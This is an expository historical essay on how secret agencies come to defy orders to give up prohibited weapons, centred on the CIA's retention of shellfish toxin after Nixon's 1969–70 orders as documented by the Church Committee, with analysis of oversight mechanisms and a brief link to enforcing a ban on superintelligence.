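# Intelligence agencies and secret military programs that defy orders to give up prohibited weapons

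## What has to happen for a leader's order to bind a secret agency

Heads of government sometimes order their intelligence services, armed forces or weapons laboratories to give up a weapon, because a treaty forbids it or because they judge the country better off without it. Whether the weapon disappears depends on officials the leader rarely meets, whose work most of the government never sees. In 1970 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, a poison of biological origin, although President Richard Nixon had ordered such stocks destroyed. Only a small staff knew of it for the next five years, according to testimony in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the record of a Senate investigation.

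A "secret agency" here means an intelligence service, or a military or scientific office that hides its work from most of its own government. How orders to such agencies fail, and how a leader would find out, now matters for AI as well as for weapons. Some people propose that states ban superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work, and such a ban would have to bind each state's secret agencies as well as its companies. The evidence on whether it could comes mostly from older weapons. The CIA toxin is the clearest case of an intelligence agency keeping a forbidden weapon. Most of the other cases concern military or scientific offices, so there is little evidence about intelligence services in particular.

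Accounts of broken weapons bans often confuse three situations that call for different remedies. A state may cheat with its leader's approval, in which case the agency is obeying its leader and deceiving other governments. An agency may continue a program, or keep what it produced, after its leader has ordered it ended and without the leader's consent. Only this second case is defiance. Finally, a leader may give the order but prefer not to know the result. This attitude is close to plausible denial, the practice of arranging secret work so that a leader can credibly say he did not know of it. Senator John Stennis, though not a head of government, expressed the same attitude in 1973 when the director of the CIA tried to brief him on operations abroad. "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!" he answered, as Johnson (2003) recounts in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*.

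Foreign inspectors can expose a state that cheats on purpose. To catch an agency that defies orders, a leader needs his own inspectors, and they help only if he wants to know what they find. Historians struggle to tell these cases apart because a hidden weapon is consistent with deliberate cheating by the state, defiance by the agency, or a leader who preferred not to know. A leader of the last kind will have left few papers that reveal his preference.

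### The steps between an order and a destroyed weapon

An order has to pass six steps before a leader can rely on it.

1. The leader issues it, in terms that identify the weapon.
2. It reaches the custodian, the official who physically holds the weapon, material or records. Nathan Gordon, the CIA chemist who took in the toxin, told the Church Committee that he never heard of any instruction from the agency's director or the deputy director for plans to destroy the stock, though accounts of what his superiors told him differ.
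3. The custodian reads it as applying to what he holds. The CIA storeroom contained other poisons that officials considered exempt because nobody meant them as general weapons of war, according to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*.
4. Someone matches it to a full inventory. In January 1970 the Defense Department told six laboratories at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research center, to list all their biological agents, and later messages added toxins, a Pentagon adviser told the Church Committee. A list of the Army's holdings would still miss a bottle that had moved to another agency.
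5. The custodian carries it out.
6. Somebody checks, preferably an outside verifier, meaning a person or body that the agency does not control.

Small weaknesses add up along such a chain. Suppose the leader has issued the order and each of the five remaining steps independently succeeds 90% of the time (an invented figure). The chance that all five succeed is 0.9^5, or about 59%. For all five to succeed 95% of the time, each would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

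The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this kind of calculation famous. It makes the success of any federal program look like a paradox. Alexander (1989) tested their model in *Improbable Implementation* and concluded that the result depends on the model's assumptions and that the probabilities have no empirical basis. The 90% above has no empirical basis either. It illustrates how a chain of fairly reliable steps can be unreliable as a whole, but it is not an estimate of how often agencies obey.

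Independence is the weakest of the assumptions. With the same five reliabilities, the chance that all the steps succeed could be anywhere from 50%, if no two ever fail on the same occasion, to 90%, if they always fail together because one obstructive official controls them all.

Clustering also matters because it can defeat the final check, which, unlike the other steps, lets a leader learn of a failure and repeat the order. With the same invented numbers, the four steps before the check all hold about 66% of the time. A check that catches nine failures in ten, with a correction each time, would raise the share of weapons destroyed to about 97%. That gain disappears if whatever caused the failure also keeps the inspector from seeing it. For example, an inspector who works from the custodian's list will not look for an item the custodian left off it.

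An order to destroy a weapon can pass down the whole chain of command without reaching anyone who knows the weapon exists. Secret agencies are prone to this because they practice compartmentation, which limits knowledge of a program to named people, so that even senior colleagues may not know about it. William Colby, then director of the CIA, told the Church Committee that "extreme compartmentation" had marked the agency's work with Fort Detrick from the outset, with only two or three CIA officers cleared for it at any time. The practice has a sound purpose, since people who don't know about a program can't betray it to a foreign service.

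### When keeping the weapon pays

A custodian may also disobey deliberately, rather than through ignorance or carelessness. Economists and political scientists describe this as a principal-agent problem. A principal (here the head of government) relies on an agent (the agency) to act for him, and the agent knows things that the principal does not. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) describe this relationship between voters and politicians. Voters can hold politicians to account through rewards and sanctions, but these lose their effect when voters cannot observe what the politicians did.

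A simple condition follows. Let V be the value to the agency of keeping the weapon, p the chance that the leader finds out, and F the penalty if he does. The agency gains by keeping the weapon when

V > p × F.

If the penalty is ten times the weapon's value to the agency, the agency gains by keeping it whenever the chance of detection is below one in ten. A leader can therefore raise either the chance of detection or the penalty, but a severe penalty does little where detection is very unlikely.

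The condition treats the agency as one person, but the weapon may be valued mainly by a single official, while the penalty for keeping it falls on someone else. The retired branch chief who said he had kept the CIA's toxin explained that it was too costly and difficult to isolate to be worth destroying. *Presidential directives in a resistant bureaucracy* (2020) models a president who can remove political appointees but not career staff, and who cannot observe how much each contributed to a directive's success. In that model, the formal power to issue directives and dismiss subordinates can give a president real authority, but does not guarantee it. When a career officer hides a weapon from his own superiors, the people the president can most easily dismiss may have known nothing about it.

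The condition also does not apply to a custodian who never received the order, or who honestly thought it covered something else, because he is not weighing the risk of detection against the penalty. Harsher punishment would not change his conduct, but a more clearly written order and a complete inventory might well do so.

### Patrols and alarms

The deliberate case depends largely on p. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways Congress oversees executive agencies, which also apply to a president or prime minister. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, looking for violations and discouraging them by its presence. In "fire alarm" oversight, it creates rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions and bring charges against agencies,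 and it acts when somebody complains. According to Johnson, McCubbins and Schwartz found fire alarms more prominent in Congress, but later research on domestic policy found police patrols more common.

Alarms require almost nothing from the overseer, and an official who expects a complaint may behave well without one. But they depend on the interests of whoever has to raise them. Cameron and Gordon cite a model of service bureaucracies in which clients complain when an official refuses them a benefit and stay silent when he grants one they do not deserve. They also describe the opposite problem, a watcher who complains so often that the overseer stops listening.

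A retained weapon produces no complaints, because it injures nobody while it sits in a vault and the few who know of it have usually agreed to keep it. Grossman and Simon (2008) argue in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* that Congress has few outsiders it can rely on to raise the alarm about intelligence, so it depends on leaks and tips from within. They quote Representative Rush Holt's remark that whistle-blowing "is not a respected tradition in the intelligence community". Their main example is the National Security Agency's monitoring of international calls and emails without warrants, which came under wide public and congressional scrutiny only after the *New York Times* revealed it in 2005. President George W. Bush had authorized that program, so the agency was not defying him, but the case shows how much an overseer may depend on a single leak.

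Patrols do not depend on a complaint, but they can still miss what the agency does not volunteer. Former senator Mike DeWine told a reporter that intelligence officials answer questions, "but you have to ask the right questions". Overseers cannot ask about a storeroom they have never heard of. To find a hidden weapon, a patrol therefore needs the right to enter rooms and compare their contents with records, which hearings alone do not provide.

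Scholars have long disagreed about how far oversight solves the problem. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two camps. One assumes that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, so legislators who delegate give up control. The other points to the extensive use of oversight and assumes that it is enough. The second view is reasonable for ordinary agencies, because farmers, firms and patients notice what those agencies do. It is much harder to defend for a program that only two or three people know exists.

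### What research on presidential orders has found

Mayer begins *With the Stroke of a Pen* (2001) with Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower would sit in the president's office and say "Do this! Do that!" and that nothing would happen. In *Executive orders are not always effective and presidential attempts to gain control*, Joshua Kennedy (2014) tracked how agencies responded to American executive orders from 1989 to 2011. He counted a response when an agency published a final rule that cited the order as part of its authority. The baseline probability of a response was slightly under 2.5%. It rose to about 8.5% when the order named the agency, to about 35% when the order asked for a formal rule, and to over 67% when it did both.

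The baseline is low partly because many orders need no rule, such as one that sets up a temporary advisory committee, and Kennedy warns against treating every missing rule as disobedience. The differences between kinds of order are more useful. Agencies respond far more often when the president specifies who must act and what document they must produce. For a weapons ban, the nearest equivalent would be an order that names each office holding the weapon and demands a signed certificate of destruction, though no study has tested whether secret agencies respond in the same way.

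Kennedy also found that agencies responded less when their heads were further from the president ideologically and when political appointees made up a larger share of the staff. The ideology of the agency as a whole made no significant difference. Kennedy suspects that agencies with more appointees lose competence, but he did not test that. If he is right, a leader who fills a weapons office with loyalists may have less control over it.

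Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025), in *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, studied 103 orders issued between 1988 and 2004. Agencies with more structural insulation from the president responded less to orders that the White House had drafted without them. Agencies responded more when an order was specific and when they had the capacity to comply. A leader who expects resistance has good reason to draft a ban in private, but an insulated agency is then less likely to act on it.

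All these results may overstate a weapons ban's chances of success. Agencies outside the president's own office draft about 44% to 49% of executive orders almost entirely by themselves, according to a book by Andrew Rudalevige reviewed in Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Those agencies presumably already want to do what the orders require, whereas the custodians of a weapon they spent years developing would not want to destroy it.

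### Why the known cases give no rate of defiance

The known cases are not a reliable guide to how often agencies defy orders to give up prohibited weapons, because the records of both defiance and compliance are incomplete. Successful defiance stays hidden, and historians have little to write about when an agency quietly destroys its stock.

These omissions skew the record in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that leaders issue 100 such orders and agencies defy ten of them, a true rate of 10%. If investigators uncover five of the ten, and historians write up only five of the 90 cases of obedience, defiance will make up half of the recorded cases. If investigators uncover only one, and historians write up 45 cases of obedience, it will make up about 2%.

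Discovery also depends on the country. The CIA case is so well documented because Colby repeatedly directed staff to report questionable past activities, which brought the project to light, and a Senate committee then questioned the officials in public. A government with no such committee could have a similar bottle in storage and leave no record of it. A list of known cases will therefore lean toward countries that investigate themselves, or whose governments fell and left their files and former officials behind, so a country's absence from the list is weak evidence that its agencies obeyed.

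## An order that did not reach the storeroom: the CIA and shellfish toxin, 1969 to 1970

Historians can trace Nixon's order on toxins through the CIA and see roughly where it stopped, because a Senate committee questioned officials under oath. The order had to pass from Richard Helms, the agency's director, to Thomas Karamessines, his deputy for covert operations, then to Sidney Gottlieb, who ran the Technical Services Division, and then to Nathan Gordon, the chemist whose branch kept the toxin. Helms, Karamessines and Gordon testified in September 1975, and their accounts conflict. Gottlieb did not testify at those hearings, so the evidence about what he knew comes from the other three.

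### Three months of orders

Nixon gave the order in stages. On November 25, 1969, he renounced biological warfare and announced that he had ordered the Defense Department "to make recommendations about the disposal of existing stocks of bacteriological weapons". The same day his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, sent out National Security Decision Memorandum 35 (NSDM 35), one of the memoranda that conveyed Nixon's national security decisions to departments and agencies. According to the exhibit list in the Church Committee's *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976), the transcript of the hearings on the toxin, NSDM 35 went to seven officials: the Vice President, the Secretaries of State and Defense, the Director of Central Intelligence (Helms), and the heads of the government's arms control, emergency preparedness and science offices.

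The November order did not make clear whether it covered toxins. A toxin is a poison that a living organism makes, or a synthetic copy of one. Because toxins are not alive, officials could reasonably disagree about whether a ban on biological weapons included them. An interagency group studied the question, and on February 14, 1970, the White House announced that the United States would confine its military toxin programs to defensive research, such as work on immunization. It also said Nixon had directed "the destruction of all existing toxin weapons". The announcement applied to toxins from both biological sources and chemical synthesis.

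Six days later Kissinger sent the decision, as NSDM 44, to the same seven officials. The United States would renounce producing toxins "for operational purposes", stockpiling them and using them in retaliation, whether they came from biological processes or from "chemical synthesis". He again asked the Secretary of Defense to recommend how to dispose of existing stocks.

Helms therefore knew of the policy, but another department was responsible for disposal. He told the Church Committee (1975) that nobody had asked the CIA for an inventory of its toxins and that he recalled no message on the subject from the Secretary of Defense. In Kennedy's study, agencies responded most often under two conditions, and only one was met here. Kissinger addressed NSDM 44 to the CIA's director, among others, but asked only the Pentagon for a document on existing stocks.

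### A stock that one agency owned and another kept

The toxin came from a CIA project called MKNAOMI. Under a May 1952 agreement, the Army's Special Operations Division at Fort Detrick did research and stored materials for the agency. A 1967 CIA memorandum listed the project's purposes, beginning with a stockpile of incapacitating and lethal agents "in readiness for operational use". In its later years the project did little more than maintain that stockpile.

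The CIA hid its part in the project from people at Fort Detrick and from most of its own staff. Its officers went by the Staff Support Group. Charles Senseney, an engineer in the division, told the Church Committee that the first two he met were colonels, so the group looked like part of the military. Edward Schantz, the chemist who had purified much of the division's shellfish toxin, worked at Fort Detrick for 28 years and held a top secret clearance. He testified that he might have guessed at the CIA's involvement but had no direct knowledge of it.

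The CIA's part of the project was very small. When Gordon took over its Biology Branch in February 1968, the staff consisted of him and a project officer, David Boston. A consultant, Alex Batlin, came in about once a week. A year later the branch merged into the Chemistry Branch, which Gordon then headed. The agency's list of its holdings at Fort Detrick had about a dozen materials on it, including 5 grams of shellfish toxin, and the staff copied the list from one year to the next. Gordon told the Church Committee that neither he nor Boston had ever questioned the quantities.

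His superiors had only a vague idea of where the agency's poisons were. Helms thought all the CIA's biological weapons were at Fort Detrick. Karamessines thought so too, except that the Technical Services Division might have a small amount itself. He was closer to the truth. The committee's chief counsel, citing a CIA inventory, said the agency's storeroom in Washington had held several lethal substances before the shellfish toxin arrived. Gordon, who was responsible for the storeroom, said he had not known of any.

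### What each man said he did

Early in his administration, Nixon told a meeting of the National Security Council, with Helms present, that he wanted a study of biological warfare. The council's staff prepared the options for Nixon to decide on, but Helms did not tell them about the CIA's stock. He explained to the Church Committee that such study groups did not learn of secret intelligence activities unless Kissinger or someone else specifically asked that they be briefed. "So this was the custom, not an exception to the rule," he said. He did not recall telling Kissinger or Nixon either. He suggested that Nixon might have learned of the program during his eight years as vice president, but conceded that he did not know.

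Helms defended his silence by pointing out that the president had not yet decided when the study began. That is a fair defense for the months of the study, but it does not explain why he said nothing after November 25. Because of his silence, the officials who drafted the orders had no reason to include CIA stocks or assign anyone to find them. Gordon later suggested that if the National Security Council had asked the CIA for a report on such materials, much of the affair would have come to light at the time.

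After the decision, Helms and Karamessines agreed that they had, in Helms's words, "no choice but to comply". Everything after that was oral. Karamessines testified that he told Gottlieb to end the project and return any such material the CIA held to Fort Detrick for destruction. He said Gottlieb fully agreed and later reported that he had carried out the instructions and had also arranged for a Fort Detrick scientist to keep the agency informed about defensive research. Karamessines told Helms, and neither of them pursued the matter further.

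Gordon swore that he never received any such instruction and described a different sequence of events. On February 16, two days after the White House announcement, he dictated a three-page draft memorandum entitled "Contingency Plan for Stockpile of Biological Warfare Agents". The draft, meant for Karamessines to sign and send to Helms, included the option of moving the CIA's stock from Fort Detrick to a private laboratory. Nobody signed it, and both Karamessines and Helms denied having seen it. Gordon testified that Gottlieb had approved the draft but decided, probably on February 19, not to send it forward. Gottlieb chose to leave MKNAOMI instead. A day or so later Gordon went to Fort Detrick, ended the project, and told the Army it could do as it saw fit with everything it was holding for the agency.

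The accounts agree that the project ended in February 1970 but differ on whether anyone ordered the toxin destroyed. The order may have changed as it passed down the chain of command. Nixon wanted toxin stocks destroyed. Helms, in his testimony, spoke mostly of terminating the program. By the time Gordon reached Fort Detrick, he understood that he was to withdraw from a joint project, and he left the Army to decide what to do with the project's products.

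If Gordon's dates are right, Gottlieb could have been largely truthful when he reported that the work was done. For a few days around February 20, the CIA had given up its stock at Fort Detrick, and the Army had orders to destroy such material. Gordon took the toxin back only afterward and, by his own account, told neither Gottlieb nor anyone else above him. Karamessines gave no date for Gottlieb's report, so this is conjecture. If it is correct, the report became seriously misleading only after Gottlieb made it, and only a later check of the storeroom could have corrected it.

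Nobody checked whether the toxin was gone. Helms said he had never searched the agency's facilities because he trusted men he had worked with for many years, whose word was "as good as writing it in letters of blood". When the committee's chairman, Senator Frank Church, asked who had told him that the toxins were gone, Helms answered that he had read about it in the newspapers, "in addition to everything else". The press could have known only of the Army's stocks, so reports that the Army had obeyed may have helped reassure Helms about the CIA. The CIA had an inspector general who checked whether officers were following directives, but Helms asked what normal practice would be for something he did not know existed.

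Another reason Gordon never saw NSDM 44, Helms said, was that it was classified secret and the White House at that time strictly limited the circulation of such papers inside the agency. Helms supposed that he had passed it to Karamessines and that it had gone no lower. Gordon learned of the policy from the newspapers. Church objected that the people in charge of the toxins should have received some directive based on the memorandum. Helms agreed and said he thought Gottlieb had issued one. He said that with hindsight he would have given the order in writing.

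Helms denied that compartmentation was to blame: "Maybe human communication was at fault, but not compartmentation." His denial is hard to reconcile with the rest of his testimony. Such secrecy kept the CIA's stock out of the White House study, and a similar restriction kept the president's order from the man with the key to the storeroom.

### The call from Fort Detrick

Gordon testified that Senseney telephoned him some days after Gordon had ended the project. The Army was about to list the CIA's stock for destruction, and Senseney asked whether the agency wanted to keep its 5 grams of shellfish toxin. Gordon consulted Boston and Batlin and said yes. The toxin was carried by hand to Washington and put in a freezer in the vaulted storeroom. Nobody logged the toxin, and nobody took an inventory of the room during Gordon's time.

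Senseney told the Church Committee that he had made no such call. He supposed that someone more senior, probably the division's chief, a Dr. Cowan, had asked the CIA what to do with its property. "It was not offered," he said. He remembered Cowan telling a colleague to prepare the toxin for delivery because the agency wanted it back. Senseney worked on equipment and did not handle toxins, and he admitted that much of his account was surmise. Gordon acknowledged that the caller might have been Senseney's superior.

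The two accounts differ on who was evading the order. Gordon's implies that Army staff who were under instructions to destroy toxins looked for somewhere else to keep one of them, while Senseney's implies that they asked an owner a routine question and the CIA chose to recover a forbidden material. Cowan could have helped settle the matter, and Senator Howard Baker asked to interview him, but he did not testify at the three days of hearings.

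In either version, the toxin survived because people confused ownership with custody. Senseney said that the division was prepared to destroy everything, but that much of the material in its store belonged to another agency. Its staff sawed up and melted down their own weapons hardware, but did not think the CIA's toxin was theirs to destroy. Once the CIA had the toxin, Gordon reasoned that the order applied only to the Defense Department.

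The date of the transfer is also in dispute. On February 17 the division prepared an inventory that showed slightly more than 2 grams of shellfish toxin. Robert Andrews, an adviser to the Pentagon's general counsel, thought the CIA's toxin had probably left the day before, because the inventory should otherwise have listed it. He found the timing "very unusual". Senator Walter Mondale said the inventory came close to being a fraud, because the division had waited until the toxin was gone to prepare it.

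Gordon's account points to a later date. His draft of February 16 treated the stock as still at Fort Detrick, and he said he accepted the toxin late that month. Two sheets of paper about the toxin, which investigators found with it in 1975, are dated February 18. They fit Gordon's chronology better than Andrews's, unless somebody put them there afterward. If Gordon was right, the toxin was still in the division's store when the division left it off the inventory. The omission may not have been deceptive, because Gordon understood that the Army listed the CIA's holdings separately from its own. But Andrews believed that the Pentagon's instructions, once amended to include toxins, required the division to report it.

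### Five grams expected, eleven held

Gordon said he never opened the containers. When Boston opened them in 1975, he found almost 11 grams, more than twice the amount on the CIA's list. Schantz estimated for the Church Committee (1975) that this was about a third of all the shellfish toxin ever produced.

Gordon said that the Special Operations Division had added about 6 grams of its own to the 5 that belonged to the CIA. If so, the Army had used the transfer to save its own toxin from destruction as well. Andrews called it "a reasonable inference" that all 11 grams belonged to the agency, because both containers were marked "P600", which the Army's inspector general identified as an account number for money that the CIA supplied to the division.

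The labels lend some support to Andrews. One can carried a label for 5 grams of stockpile toxin. The other can's label named a Public Health Service laboratory in Rhode Island and used the phrase "working fund investigation", and the Army called the CIA's money "working funds". The second can may therefore have been a CIA purchase that was never added to the CIA's list. But each witness had an interest in his own version, since Andrews's cleared the Army of hiding a stock and Gordon's cleared Gordon of having known what he was accepting. Senator Richard Schweiker pointed out that the labels were on top of the cans, where anybody picking one up would see them, but Gordon did not remember reading them.

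Better records might have resolved this, but Schantz kept no record of how much toxin he gave the division. He guessed that it came to 10 or 15 grams over the years. As the division was closing, he asked its chief for any unused toxin for public health work. He received 100 milligrams and assumed that was all there was. The lists from February 1970 showed 5 grams at the CIA and a little over 2 at the division. An inspector who added the two would have looked for about 7 grams. If the inventory's 2 grams were separate from the CIA's 11, more than 13 grams existed.

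### Gordon's case for keeping it

Gordon gave the Church Committee two reasons for believing he had not disobeyed Nixon's order. He said that Nixon had banned biological weapons and shellfish toxin was a chemical. He also said that the order concerned military programs and the CIA was not a military organization.

The argument that the toxin was a chemical has some scientific basis. Toxins are not alive, and Gordon noted that both the Army's chemical laboratory and its biological laboratory had worked on shellfish toxin. He also found support in the White House's February 14 announcement, which described toxins as "chemical substances, not living organisms". The argument might have been defensible if the November order had been the only one.

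The argument that shellfish toxin was exempt contradicts the wording of NSDM 44. Kissinger's order covered toxins produced by biological processes or by chemical synthesis, which together include every way of obtaining one. Gordon protested that shellfish toxin was not, in the truest sense, a product of synthesis because it began with living things, but that puts it in the biological category. Calling it a chemical does not exempt it either, because the White House had called all toxins chemicals in the same announcement that banned them. Schantz, who knew the substance better than anyone, testified that there was "no question whatsoever" that the order covered it.

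The argument about military programs is stronger. The White House used the words "military programs" on February 14, and NSDM 44 opened with a reference to a review of such programs. Senator Robert Morgan had a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense on how to implement the decision, addressed only to officials inside the Defense Department. He could find no guidelines sent to the CIA. Morgan told Gordon that the fault lay "at a higher level".

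Still, Kissinger wrote in NSDM 44 that "the United States" would renounce stockpiling toxins, and he sent the memorandum to Richard Helms, the CIA's director. Asked whether the president's order applied to the agency, Helms replied, "Certainly." He said Nixon wanted the toxins gone, whether the Army or the CIA had them.

Gordon's conduct also undermines both arguments. In the first paragraph of his February 16 draft, he noted that the president had extended the ban to toxin weapons, and he then listed paralytic shellfish poison among the materials at risk. Senator Walter Huddleston asked why a man who thought the CIA exempt would need a contingency plan. Gordon's partial answer was that the stock was in an Army laboratory and the Army was going to destroy it. But he added that he and his colleagues "rethought the question" of shellfish toxin after the call from Fort Detrick, and they arrived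 at the chemical argument only when they had the chance to keep the toxin.

He also testified that his group would never have accepted the offer if it had not judged the toxin to be a chemical. That is hard to reconcile with his other defense, because if the order did not bind the CIA, the group could have kept the toxin whether it was chemical or biological.

Gordon told Church that he would have acted differently if he had seen NSDM 44, provided that it came down to him through the proper channels. This is plausible because the memorandum would have shown him that Kissinger had sent the decision to the director of the CIA, which bears directly on the claim that the order was the Pentagon's business. He could not have learned this from the newspapers, although the language about chemical synthesis was already public. Helms could have told him in a one-line instruction without revealing any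 secret document.

Gordon kept the toxin out of thrift and to have it ready if higher authority ever asked for it. He agreed, in what he called a philosophical vein, that a later president might want such a material. Helms thought that Gordon and other scientists had "conspired, if you like, or colluded" to put the toxin somewhere safe, and their motives seemed decent to him. Gordon consulted neither a lawyer nor a superior. The evidence is consistent with his having half known that the order covered the toxin and deliberately avoided asking.

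The policy allowed some of the toxin to be kept, but only for defensive research. Schweiker cited an Army memorandum showing that another part of the Defense Department had reported about 3 grams through official channels and apparently received the National Security Council's approval to keep them for research. Gordon called that request "very legitimate", but his own purpose was operational.

### The Army's stockpile

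The Defense Department received the same secret memorandum. Schantz was not sure that he had seen NSDM 44 itself, but he told the Church Committee that he and his colleagues had "essentially this very same statement" spelled out for them. The department had passed on the order's substance without having to circulate the document. Andrews gave the committee a chronology of what the department and the White House did next.

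| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 28, 1969 | An assistant secretary of defense announces Nixon's decision within the department |
| December 17, 1969 | The Secretary of Defense assigns responsibility for each part of the decision |
| January 7, 1970 | The department sets up a task force on inventories |
| February 17, 1970 | The Army tells Fort Detrick and its supply command to add bulk toxins to the disposal plans |
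| February 28, 1970 | The department relays NSDM 44 to the offices concerned |
| March 18, 1970 | A senior research official directs the disposal of all excess toxin |
| July 6, 1970 | The Secretary of Defense sends Nixon his recommendations |
| December 15, 1970 | The White House announces Nixon's approval of the detailed plan |
| November 10, 1972 | The Army reports that it has destroyed the entire stockpile, at a cost of $15 million |

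The Army carried out the main program at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, and the process took almost three years from Nixon's first announcement. At each stage, an official had to produce a document for someone else. The CIA's procedure consisted of a few conversations, and the only known document from the time about what to do with the stock is Gordon's unsigned draft.

The Pentagon's record was somewhat worse than this comparison suggests. Andrews could find no records showing how the laboratories disposed of their small quantities of toxin, and Senseney said he had received only spoken instructions about destroying his equipment. Fort Detrick had also sent shellfish toxin to more than 60 outside institutions, and Andrews knew of no guidance on what to do with material outside the department. Most importantly, the Special Operations Division was part of the Army, and its staff handed the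 toxin to the CIA even though they worked where the policy had been spelled out. The written procedure worked well for a large stockpile that everyone knew about, but much less well for a few grams in a freezer under another agency's name.

In January 1973 a committee of the National Security Council reported to Nixon that programs for disposing of biological weapons were "now virtually complete" and that laboratories would keep small amounts for defensive research. The committee had no inventory from the CIA, so it could not have included the agency's toxin in that assessment.

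### What the Biological Weapons Convention added

In 1970 the only prohibition on keeping the poisons was Nixon's own order. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and came into force in 1975, so for most of the five years the CIA kept the poisons, it was violating a presidential order but not a treaty in force. Church was therefore not quite accurate when he opened the hearings by saying that the CIA had kept them for five years after the United States made an international commitment to give them up.

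States that join the Convention agree not to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins, whatever their origin or method of production, unless the type and quantity are justified by protective or other peaceful purposes. This exception, which allows defensive research, sets no limit in grams. Gordon said that 2 to 4 grams of shellfish toxin was a reasonable amount for experimental work on immunization. By that standard, the CIA had roughly three to five times that much, which was too much even if it had wanted the toxin for research.

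The Convention ruled out both of Gordon's arguments. It applied to toxins however they were produced, and it bound the United States as a whole, the CIA as well as military programs. Nixon's successors were free to reverse his policy, and Gordon had thought that one of them might. But after 1975, a president who wanted a stock of toxin for operations would have had to break the treaty or withdraw from it.

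Mondale explained to Helms that Nixon had ordered immediate destruction, while the Convention gave its members until the end of 1975. If the toxin had stayed in its freezer past that date, the United States would have been violating the Convention without its president's knowledge. The CIA's own inquiry found the toxin in the spring of 1975, months before the deadline.

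## How the toxin was found and how oversight changed

The toxin was discovered because two CIA directors told employees to report any questionable activity by the agency. James Schlesinger, who had replaced Helms, gave the instruction in 1973, and William Colby repeated it after he took over later that year. The replies filled a dossier known as the "Family Jewels", which outlined misdeeds going back to the Eisenhower administration, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. But nearly two years passed before anyone named the Fort Detrick project as something to investigate.

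In late April 1975 somebody gave a tip about the CIA's work with the Army, though not about the toxin in a freezer in Washington. Colby told the Church Committee that the information came from an officer "not directly associated with the project". Later in the same statement he credited the initial lead to a retired officer who had been a branch chief in 1970 and had kept the toxin himself. That description fits Nathan Gordon. The two accounts of the source are hard to reconcile, and no senator asked Colby to explain the difference.

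Colby gave the inquiry to Sayre Stevens, a senior official in the agency's science directorate, and it nearly stalled. The CIA's inspector general had described the poison program in a 1963 report, but the officers Stevens consulted told him the program was less serious than the report implied. Stevens admitted that he followed up less vigorously as a result, though he thought the officers had stressed the wrong aspects rather than lied. The files were also under a code name that Colby did not know until one of his officers remembered it.

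The files showed that someone had asked in 1970 what should happen to the stockpile. People familiar with the project believed that the Army had destroyed it, but the CIA could find no record of this, so the investigators searched the agency's own laboratory storage. On May 20 they found the toxin in a vault of about 8 by 10 feet, along with 8 milligrams of cobra venom. The vault's few shelves also held narcotics, hallucinogens, cough syrup and batteries. About 15 people had had access to the vault over the years, including a secretary who knew the combination. The man who had been project officer in 1970 said he did not remember how the toxin got there.

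Colby notified the White House and the chairmen of the four congressional committees that then oversaw the CIA. The Church Committee heard about the toxin in mid-June, about four weeks after the search.

The CIA interviewed Gordon, the retired branch chief, on June 30. According to Colby, Gordon recalled that his superior had told him to go to Fort Detrick and have the agency's materials destroyed. He said the CIA already had the toxin when he went, and that he passed on the instruction but did not include the toxin. Gordon later denied receiving the order and testified that the toxin arrived after the visit. If the June account is right, he concealed the toxin despite having personally received the order. Colby's version is secondhand, but the interview took place before Gordon had a public hearing to prepare for.

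By September Colby had punished nobody. At least one of the people involved still worked for the agency, and Colby said he was considering what to do and would report his decision to the committee. Gordon had retired in 1972, and Helms was ambassador to Iran. A custodian deciding in 1970 whether to keep the toxin would have been right to expect little punishment, even if it was eventually found.

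The toxin was kept under 24-hour guard. Colby said he would have liked to destroy it, but he had to keep it as possible evidence, and academic centers were asking him to give it to medical researchers. According to later accounts, the government either destroyed it or distributed it to researchers.

### What would have found it without the tip

Colby said that managers who fail to ask the right question must rely on searching the records, and this project had left few. Spending would not have revealed the toxin either. Keeping the stockpile at Fort Detrick had cost the CIA about $75,000 a year, which a budget reviewer might have questioned, but keeping a few grams in the agency's own freezer cost almost nothing. Colby's practice of comparing each program's results with its money and staff would therefore have missed them.

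Robert Andrews told the Church Committee that no Pentagon inventory he knew of showed the 11 grams of toxin either. The toxin was gone from both the Army's lists and its stocks, so an auditor who compared the two would have found no discrepancy.

A count of the storeroom would have revealed the toxin, and the CIA had several natural occasions for one. Gordon gave up the branch in April 1970 and left the agency two years later, and at some point the CIA moved the whole office from its operations directorate to its science directorate. An incoming manager who signed for the contents of the vault would have had to open the cans or at least read the labels. He would have found a problem even without the Army's transfer because, according to the CIA's inventory, the room already held about half a gram of shellfish toxin before it.

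The simplest safeguard in 1970 would have been for Helms to ask Fort Detrick to certify the destruction of each item on the CIA's list. The Army could not honestly have certified this for the 5 grams of shellfish toxin, and Helms could have asked without knowing that the storeroom existed. But the people signing the certificates might have been the same people who arranged the transfer, so somebody from outside the project would have had to watch the destruction. The Army did something similar with its own stocks, which Senator Charles Mathias said it had destroyed several times over, often in public, to convince other countries.

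Senator Gary Hart asked Colby whether there might be other poisons in other vaults. Colby said he could not be absolutely sure. He had begun requiring employees to sign an annual statement of standards, which told them to report questionable activities to him or the inspector general. This made the requests for reports more regular, but the same method had earlier taken two years to produce one tip.

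### Disobedience or aberration

Church opened the hearings by calling the retention of the toxin a "serious act of insubordination". Stevens at first resisted that description. Senator Walter Mondale offered him three explanations: deliberate disregard of the president, negligence, or a secret counter-order from higher up. Stevens rejected all three and said that technical people who knew how hard the toxin was to extract "simply could not bear to have it destroyed". When Mondale pressed him, he agreed that this was deliberate disobedience at a low level. Neither Stevens nor Colby had found any sign of a secret counter-order.

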